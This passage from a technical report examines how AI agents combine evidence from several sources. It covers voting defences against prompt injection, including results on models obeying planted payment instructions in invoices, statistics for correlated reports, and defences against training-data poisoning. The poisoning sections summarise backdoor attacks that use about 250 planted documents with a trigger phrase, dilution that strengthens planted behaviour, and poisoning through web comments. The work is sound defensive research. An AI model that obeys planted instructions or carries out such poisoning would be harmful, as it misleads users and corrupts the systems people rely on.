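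Korn tested another division of labour, in which one agent reads each document and the agents then debate. A final agent writes the answer from the transcript. Here is how it compared with three other designs against the false passage that called other sources outdated, again counting only questions that each design had answered correctly without an attack:

| Design | Attack success | Correct without an attack |
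|---|---|---|
| All ten passages in one prompt | 82% | 92% |
| One agent per passage, then debate | 46% | 57% |
| An agent that runs its own searches | 44% | 92% |
| A program that searches and compares about 2,600 passages | 24% | 92% |

The debate neutralised the attacker's rhetoric. When a false passage reached the agents, they gave the attacker's answer about half the time, whether or not the passage dismissed the other sources. But reading sources separately helped little without a reliable way to combine the answers. The agents could see one another's answers and change their own, and a language model made the final decision instead of a fixed count. Even without an attack, the system gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions. Korn cautions that this reimplementation performed well below the original, so the figures may understate how well debate works in general.

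The design with the lowest attack rate did not isolate sources. It may have done well because it compared passages systematically, or because one false passage among 2,600 has less influence than one among ten. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The design was also slow, taking a median of 80 seconds per question, compared with 6 for the single prompt.

### A test with live payments

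Pandey and colleagues tested separate reading on an agent that pays invoices. Five models each handled 80 payments and had to determine the payee, account and amount for each payment from five documents. In 54 of the payments, one document contained an instruction to change one of these details. The model read each document in a separate call, and software then accepted a value only if at most one source disagreed with it. For comparison, the same model read all five documents together and proposed a payment directly.

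| Model | Obeyed the planted instruction when reading that document alone | Unsafe payment, documents read together | Unsafe payment, separate reading and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 followed the planted instruction every time it read only the document containing it, but 72% of the time when it could also see four honest documents that contradicted it. Reading the documents separately therefore made the answer from the planted document worse, and the protection came entirely from the vote, in which four good answers outnumbered the bad one.

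When nobody was attacking, the system refused one of 26 clean payments with Opus and none with the other models. A stricter version that required three documents to agree refused up to 12% of clean payments. Although there were no unsafe payments in 54 attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5.6% per model. The planted instructions also came from templates, not from an attacker who adapted to the defence.

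A separate run compared the vote with defences based on permissions, which look at where data came from or what the agent may do with it. One defence refused any payment whose key details came only from untrusted documents. This stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate payment. Another checked each payment against a list of approved vendors and accounts and a maximum amount. It let through up to 18% of the attacks, because an attacker can choose a wrong payment that breaks no rule. It also refused every legitimate payee who was not on the list. The vote allowed no unsafe payments, got 96% to 100% of all payments right, and paid all the unlisted legitimate payees.

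That last result depends on several independent documents confirming the new payee. In practice, often only one source confirms an account number, so it still needs a trusted anchor. Pandey and colleagues copied only the logic of the permission-based defences, not the complete products. A firm could sensibly use both kinds of defence, since a spending limit still helps if the vote gives the wrong answer.

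### More calls and missing connections

Ten separate readings take less than ten times as long as one combined reading, because each call contains only a tenth of the text. Xiang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.16 to 3.65 times with all the calls on one graphics processor. Elaborate combinations add more overhead. Cordon-MAS was 2.8 times as expensive as an ordinary system. *SilentRetrieval* combined isolation with two retrieval defences, which reduced attack success to 21.3% but took 11 times the usual response time.

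A bigger drawback is that no single call can combine facts from different sources. Suppose the agent asks whether a 20-tonne lorry can cross Tarn Bridge on Monday. One source lists the bridge as open on Monday, and another gives its weight limit as 18 tonnes. Each call has only one of these facts, so both may return "I don't know", or the first may return a confident but wrong "yes".

Cordon-MAS answered 60% of questions when there was no attack, but only 40% of those that required facts from several documents. When it did answer, it was right more often than an ordinary system, so the overall share of correct answers fell only from about 53% to 49%. That may be a good trade for a firm whose staff can handle the questions it refuses.

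Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and taking a separate vote on each. The agent would ask whether the bridge is open on Monday and what its weight limit is, then would itself compare the limit with the lorry's weight. This works when the parts are known in advance. It is riskier when one answer determines the next question, because a false first answer makes every later search address the wrong question. Each step also needs its own quorum. If 80% of individual facts have enough independent sources, and the facts are unrelated, a three-step question will meet the quorum at every step only about half the time.

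Reading sources separately also means that no call can compare their dates. If three old pages give a limit of 7.5 tonnes and one new notice gives 18, the vote picks the old limit. The software should therefore record a date with each answer. For facts that change, it should compare only reports about the same period, and send the case to a human if the newest report disagrees with the rest.

### One model behind every vote

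Even when each source is read in a separate call, the answers still share a dependency if the same model reads them all. The model may misread a certain phrase every time, or fill a gap in each passage with the same wrong answer from its training.

Using a different model for each source may help less than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models. Using models from different companies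 may therefore add less independence if those models are also more accurate.

These studies mostly concern exam-style questions, where a model has to know or work out the answer. Copying an amount from an invoice is much easier, and the earlier check by Pandey and colleagues found no shared errors in that task, even when one model read every source. The worst problem was a vendor's name that contained Cyrillic letters. Some models occasionally converted them to Latin letters, so the software treated two spellings of one name as a disagreement. Haiku's inconsistent conversions caused 4% of the payments to be refused, but none of the errors led to an unsafe payment.

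The risk of a shared error therefore grows with the amount of judgement a question requires. It is much higher for "Is this company trustworthy?" than for "What amount is on this invoice?" A designer can reduce the risk by having each call return a specific fact and the exact words that support it, then using ordinary software to check that those words occur in the passage.

To test whether the model relies on its memory, the designer can take passages about well-known facts, change the key value in some, delete it from others, and have the model read each passage alone. The model should report the changed values and answer "I don't know" where the value is missing. If it keeps giving the familiar answer, the combined result will count the model's memory as evidence from every source it reads.

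## Weighting sources that partly depend on each other

Giving each origin one vote treats everything from that origin as a copy. This is right for a reprinted agency story, which adds nothing to what the agency supplied, but it wastes information when several people work separately from the same starting point. Suppose the council's engineers brief four reporters on how long Tarn Bridge will stay closed. If the engineers are wrong, all four reports will be wrong. But each reporter may also mishear something, and four reporters are unlikely to mishear it in the same way. Their reports should therefore count for more than one vote but fewer than four.

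### What several reports from one origin are worth

Bara, whose proof about the limits of text comparison came up earlier, also has a model for this situation. Each report contains two errors, one that all the reports share and one of its own:

engineers' estimate = true length + shared error

report = engineers' estimate + reporter's own error

Let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of the shared error, and ν² the variance of a reporter's own error. If the agent averages m reports, the reporters' own errors partly cancel, while the shared error stays at full size:

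variance of the average = σ² + ν² ÷ m

Suppose the engineers are typically off by three days and each reporter adds a mistake of about four days. A single report is then typically off by √(9 + 16) = 5 days, and the average of four reports by √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6 days. Even a thousand reporters could not bring the typical error below three days. Averaging four reports from separate origins, each typically off by five days, would reduce it to 2.5 days.

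The effective number of sources is how many fully independent reports would be as informative as the set the agent has. For the four reporters it is 25 ÷ 13, or about 1.9. In general, it is:

effective number = m ÷ (1 + r × (m − 1))

Here r = σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²) is the correlation between the errors of two reports, which is 0.36 in this example. If r is 0, the reports count in full. If r is 1, they count as one. For anything in between, the effective number rises towards a ceiling of 1/r:

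| Correlation (r) | 2 reports | 4 reports | 32 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Survey statisticians use the formula for samples in which people from the same group resemble one another, and Clemen and Winkler derived it for dependent experts in 1985. It is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports is equally correlated.

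A similar limit applies to votes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each does better than chance. Bara cites 2004 work by Dietrich and List in which all the jurors base their votes on the same body of evidence. The near-certainty can then disappear, because misleading evidence misleads competent jurors too.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

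Bara tested this with the same small language model and the same kind of company memos as in the wording experiment. The model had to work out each company's revenue from three figures in a somewhat inaccurate memo. Bara estimated the correlation between two readings of the same memo at 0.33, using a separate set of 100 companies. By the formula, 32 readings of a memo should then be worth about 2.8 independent ones.

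For another 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 readings of one memo and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the calculation treated the readings as independent, the range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases with one reading but only 26.3% with 32. The range had shrunk as if the readings came from 32 separate memos, although the estimates had barely improved. When the calculation accounted for the shared memo, the share of ranges containing the true revenue stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%.

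Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the range that assumed independence contained the truth 40.0% of the time, against 86.0% for the corrected range. With 16 memos, both ranges contained it 92.7% of the time. So the overconfidence came from the shared memo, not from having many reports.

The corrected range still fell short of 95% mostly because one model did all the reading and tended to repeat its own mistakes. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72, so averaging 32 readings lowered the typical error by only about 10%, compared with about 40% if the reading errors had been unrelated. Including these repeated mistakes raises r from 0.33 to about 0.81 and makes the 32 readings equivalent to 1.2 independent reports instead of 2.8. This second correction brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided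 to try it after seeing the first one fall short, but estimated its size on the separate companies.

The memos were artificial and the model was small, so the 0.72 figure shouldn't be reused elsewhere. But an agent that has ten copies of itself read the same document should expect much less evidence than ten independent readings would provide, and possibly little more than a single reading would.

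### Whether models discount copies themselves

None of this arithmetic would be necessary if a language model could see that several reports have one origin and give them less weight. The experiment with invented people by Metales and colleagues tested this directly. Besides changing the number of outlets, they sometimes told the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. In another version they added a table that listed the original source of each report. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

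| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Ten copies, with note | Three copies, with source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 51% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A model that discounted correctly would treat three labelled copies like one report, so the third column of figures should match the first. The columns don't match for any of the models. Llama and phi4 effectively ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, though it had accepted 64% of them based on a single report. It also rejected the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. When they allowed "unsure" as an answer, it chose that for every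 labelled claim, which is far more sensible.

Wording also affected acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the false claims when the three reports used different words, compared with 76% when they were identical copies. With a note that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36%. Falsely labeling identical copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. This is fairly good news for an agent's designer, since an attacker gains little by merely asserting independence. But someone who can label true reports as reprints may be able to suppress them.

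Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied the same question in nine downloadable models working on arithmetic problems. Each model saw a proposed answer from a calculator or a user, then a second message. When the two messages would each have moved the model equally on their own, together they moved it only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as far as one alone. An exact repeat of the first message added much less than a new message did.

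Only part of that discounting is sensible, because the models also gave too little combined weight to distinct messages, which should count in full if their sources are independent. Kawada and Kellis attribute this to the model partly discarding its existing view, which includes earlier messages, whenever a new message arrives. Later messages therefore weigh more than earlier ones, so an agent that relies on the model's own discounting could reach different conclusions from the same reports in a different order.

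### When an instruction to count once makes answers worse

A designer might tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested such an instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using cases where they could calculate the right answer exactly.

Each case had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports on it. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The cases differed in how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, measured as the correlation between one being right and another being right. At a correlation of 0, the three reports erred independently and shared only a source label, while at 1 they always agreed. The prompt stated all these numbers and the starting probability of the fact, so a model had enough information to calculate the correct probability.

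Suppose the fact is as likely as not to begin with, and all six reports say yes:

| Dependence | Three agreeing reports are worth | Estimate from the effective-number formula | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 78% |

The formula is slightly too generous in the middle because these are yes-or-no reports and not measurements with normal errors.

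The count-once instruction required the model to use only the earliest report from each source. In this example, that always gives 78%, which is correct if the reports are fully dependent and 20 percentage points too low if their errors are independent.

When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in 1,487 of 1,488 answers without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in every case and so threw away four useful reports out of six, which typically put their answers off by about 21 percentage points. If they had turned their probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, about seven more in every hundred would have been wrong.

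Two smaller models behaved differently. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability whatever the reports contained. It rarely followed the rule when doing so would have changed its answer, but the instruction still improved its answers somewhat when errors were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The instruction made its answers worse when dependence was 0 or 0.3 and better when it was 0.6 or 1.

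Shao and colleagues also tried a softer note, in which they said that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something, depending on how they arose. The note hardly worsened results for any of the four models, but it usually didn't improve them much either. Listing the reports under source headings had hardly any effect on average.

The two strongest models needed the numbers in the prompt to give near-perfect answers. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with a verbal description and withheld the related figures, Opus matched the full calculation in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The experiment shows that these models can do the arithmetic, but web pages don't state their correlation with other sources, so someone still has to find out how dependent the sources are.

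### When less varied evidence confirms more

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a second report is worth more if it comes from a different source. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), with a model in which two reports from one source can support a claim more strongly than one report each from two sources.

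In this model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and nobody knows which. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports "open" 20% of the time whatever the truth. The bridge is as likely to be open as closed.

- **One source says "open" twice.** If the bridge is open, the chance of this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232. If it is closed, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032. The probability that it is open is 0.232 ÷ 0.264, or 88%.
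- **Two sources say "open" once each.** If the bridge is open, the chance is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² ≈ 0.130. If it is closed, the chance is (0.8 × 0.2)² ≈ 0.026. The probability that it is open is about 84%.

The single source wins because a source that answers at random would say "open" twice only 4% of the time. Its consistency is a sign that it is reliable, and a reliable source settles the matter. In general, one source gives stronger support than two when

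(1 − chance of being reliable) × (1 − chance that an unreliable source says yes) > ½

This cannot happen if a source is more likely to be reliable than not. With the numbers above, it happens only if the source's reliability is below 37.5%.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an unreliable source's answers are independent of each other. A liar, or a newspaper with an outdated record, will repeat the same wrong answer. If an unreliable source in the example always repeats its first answer, the second report from it adds nothing and the probability falls to 69%, below the 84% for two sources. François Claveau raised this objection in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). He showed that the thesis holds again in the original comparison if unreliable sources are systematically biased. But he found that when sources can be partly independent, slightly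 more independence does not always strengthen the support. In 2019 Claveau and Olivier Grenier found further exceptions and concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

For an agent, the exceptions matter most when faults are erratic. If a sensor sometimes returns nonsense, or a model sometimes misreads a table, querying it again is a good way to catch the error. Repetition cannot expose an attacker or a persistent mistake, which are the main reasons for requiring source diversity. The exceptions seem too narrow to overturn that requirement, but they undermine any claim that more independence is always better.

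### Full count, discount or count-once

Shao and colleagues' cases make it possible to compare the rules before involving a language model at all. They calculated the average error for a full count, for the earliest report from each source, and for a majority vote within each source. Applying the effective-number formula to the same cases, with the dependence known exactly, gives a further row. The figures show how far each rule's probability typically is from the correct one, in percentage points:

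| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Discount by the formula | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| One vote per source, by majority of its reports | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| One vote per source, by its earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The two count-once rules differ a lot. Keeping only the earliest report discards any corrections in later ones and lets the first publisher represent the whole group. This is harmless for near-identical copies, which are what Metales and colleagues apply it to. For looser groups, the agent should consider everything from an origin and then give that origin one vote. Having the model read all of an origin's passages in one call, as suggested in the discussion of separate reading, comes close to this.

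The discount does best overall, but it is slightly worse than the majority rule at a dependence of 0.6. The formula reduces the weight of every report by the same factor, even when a source's reports split two to one. In that case, two opposing reports cancel, and the remaining one should get its full weight.

An agent can apply a discount to claims rather than quantities by expressing each report as a change in the log-odds of the claim, adding up the changes within a group, and dividing the total by 1 + r × (m − 1). *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes this for sources that share an author, a document history or a chain of summaries, with r estimated from past cases. Wu has not tested the method and presents it as a heuristic that is exact only when the sources are fully independent or fully dependent.

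Wu also points out that silence can be evidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each source would report it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If two of three independent sources report it, the probability that it is true is about 39%. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.1%, although a simple count gives two supporters in both cases. This applies only if all six sources covered the question, since a page about something else is not evidence against the claim. Silent sources that depend on each other should also get less weight, because four papers that rely on one agency may all omit the claim for the same reason.

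The correlation r is hard to estimate. The designer needs questions with known answers on which the same sources have reported before, and can then measure how often their errors coincide. A small sample gives too imprecise an estimate. With 100 questions and one pair of reports for each, an estimate of 0.33 is compatible with anything from about 0.14 to 0.49, which puts the ceiling between two and seven effective sources. The measurement should use the agent's own readings of the sources so that it includes the model's reading errors.

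This suggests that an agent should count copied reports once. If the reports share an origin but each may add something, and nobody has measured r, the agent should give the origin one vote based on all its reports. The discount is suitable when the record is long enough to estimate r and the agent's stated confidence affects what happens next, as with a forecast or a cost estimate. Reports should count in full only if someone has checked that the sources work separately. In doubtful cases, it is usually safer to set r too high, which makes the agent hesitate more, than too low, which makes it overconfident.

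Software should do the weighting where it can. If the designer instead relies on an instruction to the model, Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and comparing the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. How well the model obeys the instruction is the wrong measure, as Opus and Sol showed. The designer should repeat the comparison after any change of model or prompt.

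However, the agent should first check that the quorum is met with one vote per origin, and only then use the discount to decide how confident to be. A correlation measured on honest reports doesn't account for an attacker who controls the origin and can make all its reports repeat the same lie, so that r is effectively 1. If r were still set at 0.33, four reports from that origin would have an effective number of 2.0 and would satisfy a quorum of two by themselves.

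## Limiting one source's influence on training

The rules so far limit what an agent reads while it works on a question. Sources also influence the agent's language model during training, and a captured source's influence is much harder to remove there. If a page in a document store turns out to be false, someone can delete it. But training on a page makes many tiny adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and these are hard to trace back to that page. The only sure remedy may be to retrain the model without the source.

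### Separate models and a vote

Reading sources separately has an equivalent in training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed it for models that classify images:

1. Compute a number from the contents of each training item, and use it to assign the item to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Have every model classify the new image, and return the answer with the most votes.

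The assignment depends only on the item itself, so an attacker who adds items can't push honest ones into other groups. Each item that the attacker adds or removes therefore changes one group, and with it at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the lead after p changes is at least

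n₁ − n₂ − 2p

and the answer stays the same as long as this is above zero. Suppose 50 models look at a road sign, and 34 vote for "stop", 10 for "give way" and 6 for other signs. The lead is 24, so "stop" still wins after an attacker adds or removes any 11 items. A twelfth could produce a tie. (Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one item and adding another.) Even a unanimous vote among k models can tolerate no more than k/2 changes.

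These are some of the results, with the number of changes that the vote could tolerate on at least half of the test images:

| Training images | Groups | Average model correct | Vote correct | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

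Using more groups raises the ceiling of k/2 but gives each model less training data. Digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still produce a good vote. With photographs, going from 50 groups to 250 made the vote less accurate and less robust, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the winning label's lead.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each item to train several models. Further gains may be small. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

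### Keeping each origin in one group

Levine and Feizi's guarantee counts items, so it has the same weakness as a vote among passages. A newspaper with 5,000 articles would have about 100 in each of 50 groups, and could influence every vote. If the designer instead assigns whole origins to groups, f hostile origins can change at most f votes, however much they publish. By the same derivation, a lead of 24 votes then withstands 11 hostile origins. Removing a captured source later is also easier, since only one model has to be retrained or dropped.

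*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) gives a guarantee of this kind for federated learning, based on the number of hostile participants rather than poisoned items. Each model learns from a random selection of participants, and the selections can overlap. With 100 participants and 10 per model, three hostile participants would affect about 27% of the models on average. With ten separate groups of ten, they could affect up to 30%, so overlap makes little difference to the exposure.

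Honest sources also differ from one another, a problem that *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) raises for language models. A model trained only on court judgments and one trained only on recipes will disagree about many things even without an attack, and each disagreement narrows the winning answer's lead in the vote. Putting a mix of origins in each group helps. But if only one origin reports a true fact, only one model will learn it, and the others will outvote it or have no answer.

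The largest obstacle is the amount of computation and data required. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting methods can need thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single model. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. If a designer splits that text into 50 groups, each has enough for a model with only 260 million parameters, and a vote among 50 such models will not recover the abilities of the large one.

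*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to models that write text. Training takes hardly any more compute, but generating an answer takes much more. In practical tests, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The method seems most realistic for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They could fine-tune several copies on data from different origins, although anything false in the original model would still affect every copy's vote.

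### Two hundred and fifty documents

A designer who can't afford separate models might instead cap each origin's share of the training text. Whether that works depends on how the harm grows with the amount of planted text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text.

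The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and succeeded at every size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

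Anthropic says it is unclear whether this finding holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Pretraining is the initial training on a huge collection of text.

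A percentage can be a poor way to state a cap. Limiting each origin to 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the study would still let one origin supply 260 million tokens. That is about 155,000 documents of the study's average length, and the attack needed only 250. The cap also allows more documents as the dataset grows, while the number the attack needed stayed almost constant.

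A cap on the number of documents from each origin would address this directly, but it would have to be very low. To hold three hostile origins to a combined 100 documents, the number at which the attack failed, the designer could accept only 33 from each. That limit would exclude nearly all of any newspaper or encyclopedia, and the attacker could still add more websites. A cap is more feasible for a fine-tuning dataset in which a known group of contractors each write a few dozen examples.

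Training separate models might protect against this attack better than the guarantee suggests. A guarantee against 250 planted documents requires at least 500 models because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. But if the documents were spread evenly over five models, each would train on 50, half the number with which the attack failed. If the documents all came from one origin and the designer had grouped the data by origin, they would corrupt one model, and the other four could outvote it.

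### When clean data makes the attack stronger

A later experiment found that diluting planted data can make it more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

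Their explanation is that the planted lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name Michael or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists involve the same task without the name, so they lead the model to connect German with the name.

This effect does not depend on number lists or on one model teaching another. In a second experiment, the planted examples were 600 outdated bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers from 8% to 72% in one model and to 77% in another. The number of planted examples still mattered, since the share was 8% when the second model was trained on only 100 of them in a dataset of the same total size.

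Lowering an origin's share of the training data by adding similar material from elsewhere is not always safe. Training a test model on one origin's data and checking how it behaves can also miss harm that appears only when that data is combined with other data.

### Harms that depend on the share

Percentages are more useful when the training data contains both true and false statements about the same fact. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued training four models on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts (one false statement was that Marseille is the capital of France). When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

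A cap on each source's share could limit this harm, but it has to apply to the statements about each fact rather than to the whole dataset. A website that supplies 0.001% of all training text may supply 90% of the text about Tarn Bridge.

General damage to a model's quality also depends on the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the researchers measured how much worse a model predicted clean text after training on a dataset with a poisoned share ε. The increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, roughly followed

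increase ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. In one version of the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, a is below 1, and halving the share then removes less than half of the damage. A designer would have to measure a before relying on a percentage.

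### One author on thousands of websites

Any cap in training also needs a good definition of an origin. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, and estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set:

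- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- The software that extracts text from pages kept 72% of the comments.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for an openly published training set called Dolma 3.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted planted text in 250 training documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, only about 6,000 of which would have comment sections. Automated posting makes this feasible, but the planted text might be too short to create a backdoor. The comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens.

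Planted comments can also shift a model's opinions. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% of test cases to 63.7%. The same share shifted the smallest model's preference by only 3 percentage points. The larger model had read more text and therefore more planted comments, so the result is consistent with the number of comments mattering, though the model's size may also have contributed. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the effect on the largest model fell to about 2 points.

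A cap per website would not stop this attack, because each site contributes only a comment or two. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the page. If a designer keeps them, it is safest to treat all comments from unidentified people as coming from the single "unknown" origin described earlier.

### A model that learns from the news

A system that keeps training on new text has to decide which claims to accept. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a small language model that received news reports over 30 days. The reports covered 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to facts the model had already learned, and 171 lies. After each batch of 16 reports, the model trained on the claims that passed an acceptance rule, along with some accepted earlier.

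Half of the true claims had one independent source, 30% had two and 20% had three. The lies arrived in one of three ways:

- **Copying:** one origin published a lie, and ten other outlets copied it word for word.
- **Rewriting:** the ten other outlets published it in new words.
- **Collusion:** two separate sources agreed to tell the same lie.

In this simulation, the copy detector had a 92% chance of recognising a word-for-word copy and no chance of recognising a rewrite, the rates from the earlier tests on real text. A chain is a group of reports that the detector has linked. The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted:

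| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Lies by collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two chains | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report per chain | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Simulated judge, 90% accurate | 90% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
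| Two chains and the simulated judge | 44% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

Accepting any claim with at least three reports did worst, because every copied lie had eleven reports and most true claims had fewer than three. This rule stopped collusion only because the colluders published two reports each time, and a third would have got their claim accepted.

Requiring two chains still let in 57% of the copied lies. This matches the chance that the detector misses at least one of the ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰), which would rise to about 81% with twenty copies.

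Showing a language model one report from each chain and having it judge the claim worked better. This lowered the share of copied lies accepted by 24 percentage points for phi4, 22 for Llama 3.2, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also lowered the share of true claims accepted by between 0.5 and 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least because it usually accepts a claim after seeing a single report. With phi4 as judge, the share of lies about invented people that the learner absorbed fell from 83% to 51%.

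In this set-up, whether the learner admitted a claim mattered far more than how often it then saw that claim. It absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained on each claim only once.

### The price of requiring two sources

A quorum can cause a system to reject many true claims. With the simulated judge, adding the two-chain requirement reduced copied lies from 12% to 8% but cut the true claims accepted from 90% to 44%. No language model in the experiment was nearly as accurate as this judge, so a real system would have more to gain from the extra check, but it would still lose true claims.

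That loss depends on how many true claims have only one source. In a separate set of runs, Metales and colleagues varied this share and compared counting with phi4's judgment of one report per chain:

| True claims with a single source | True claims accepted by requiring two chains | Change in true claims when phi4 sees one report per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −1.0 points |
| 50% | 50% | Not reported |
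| 80% | 22% | −2.6 points |

These runs assumed a slightly better copy detector, but the two-chain rule still accepted 43–46% of the copied lies. Removing copies before phi4 received the evidence lowered the share of copied lies it accepted by 27 to 29 percentage points, regardless of the share of single-source claims.

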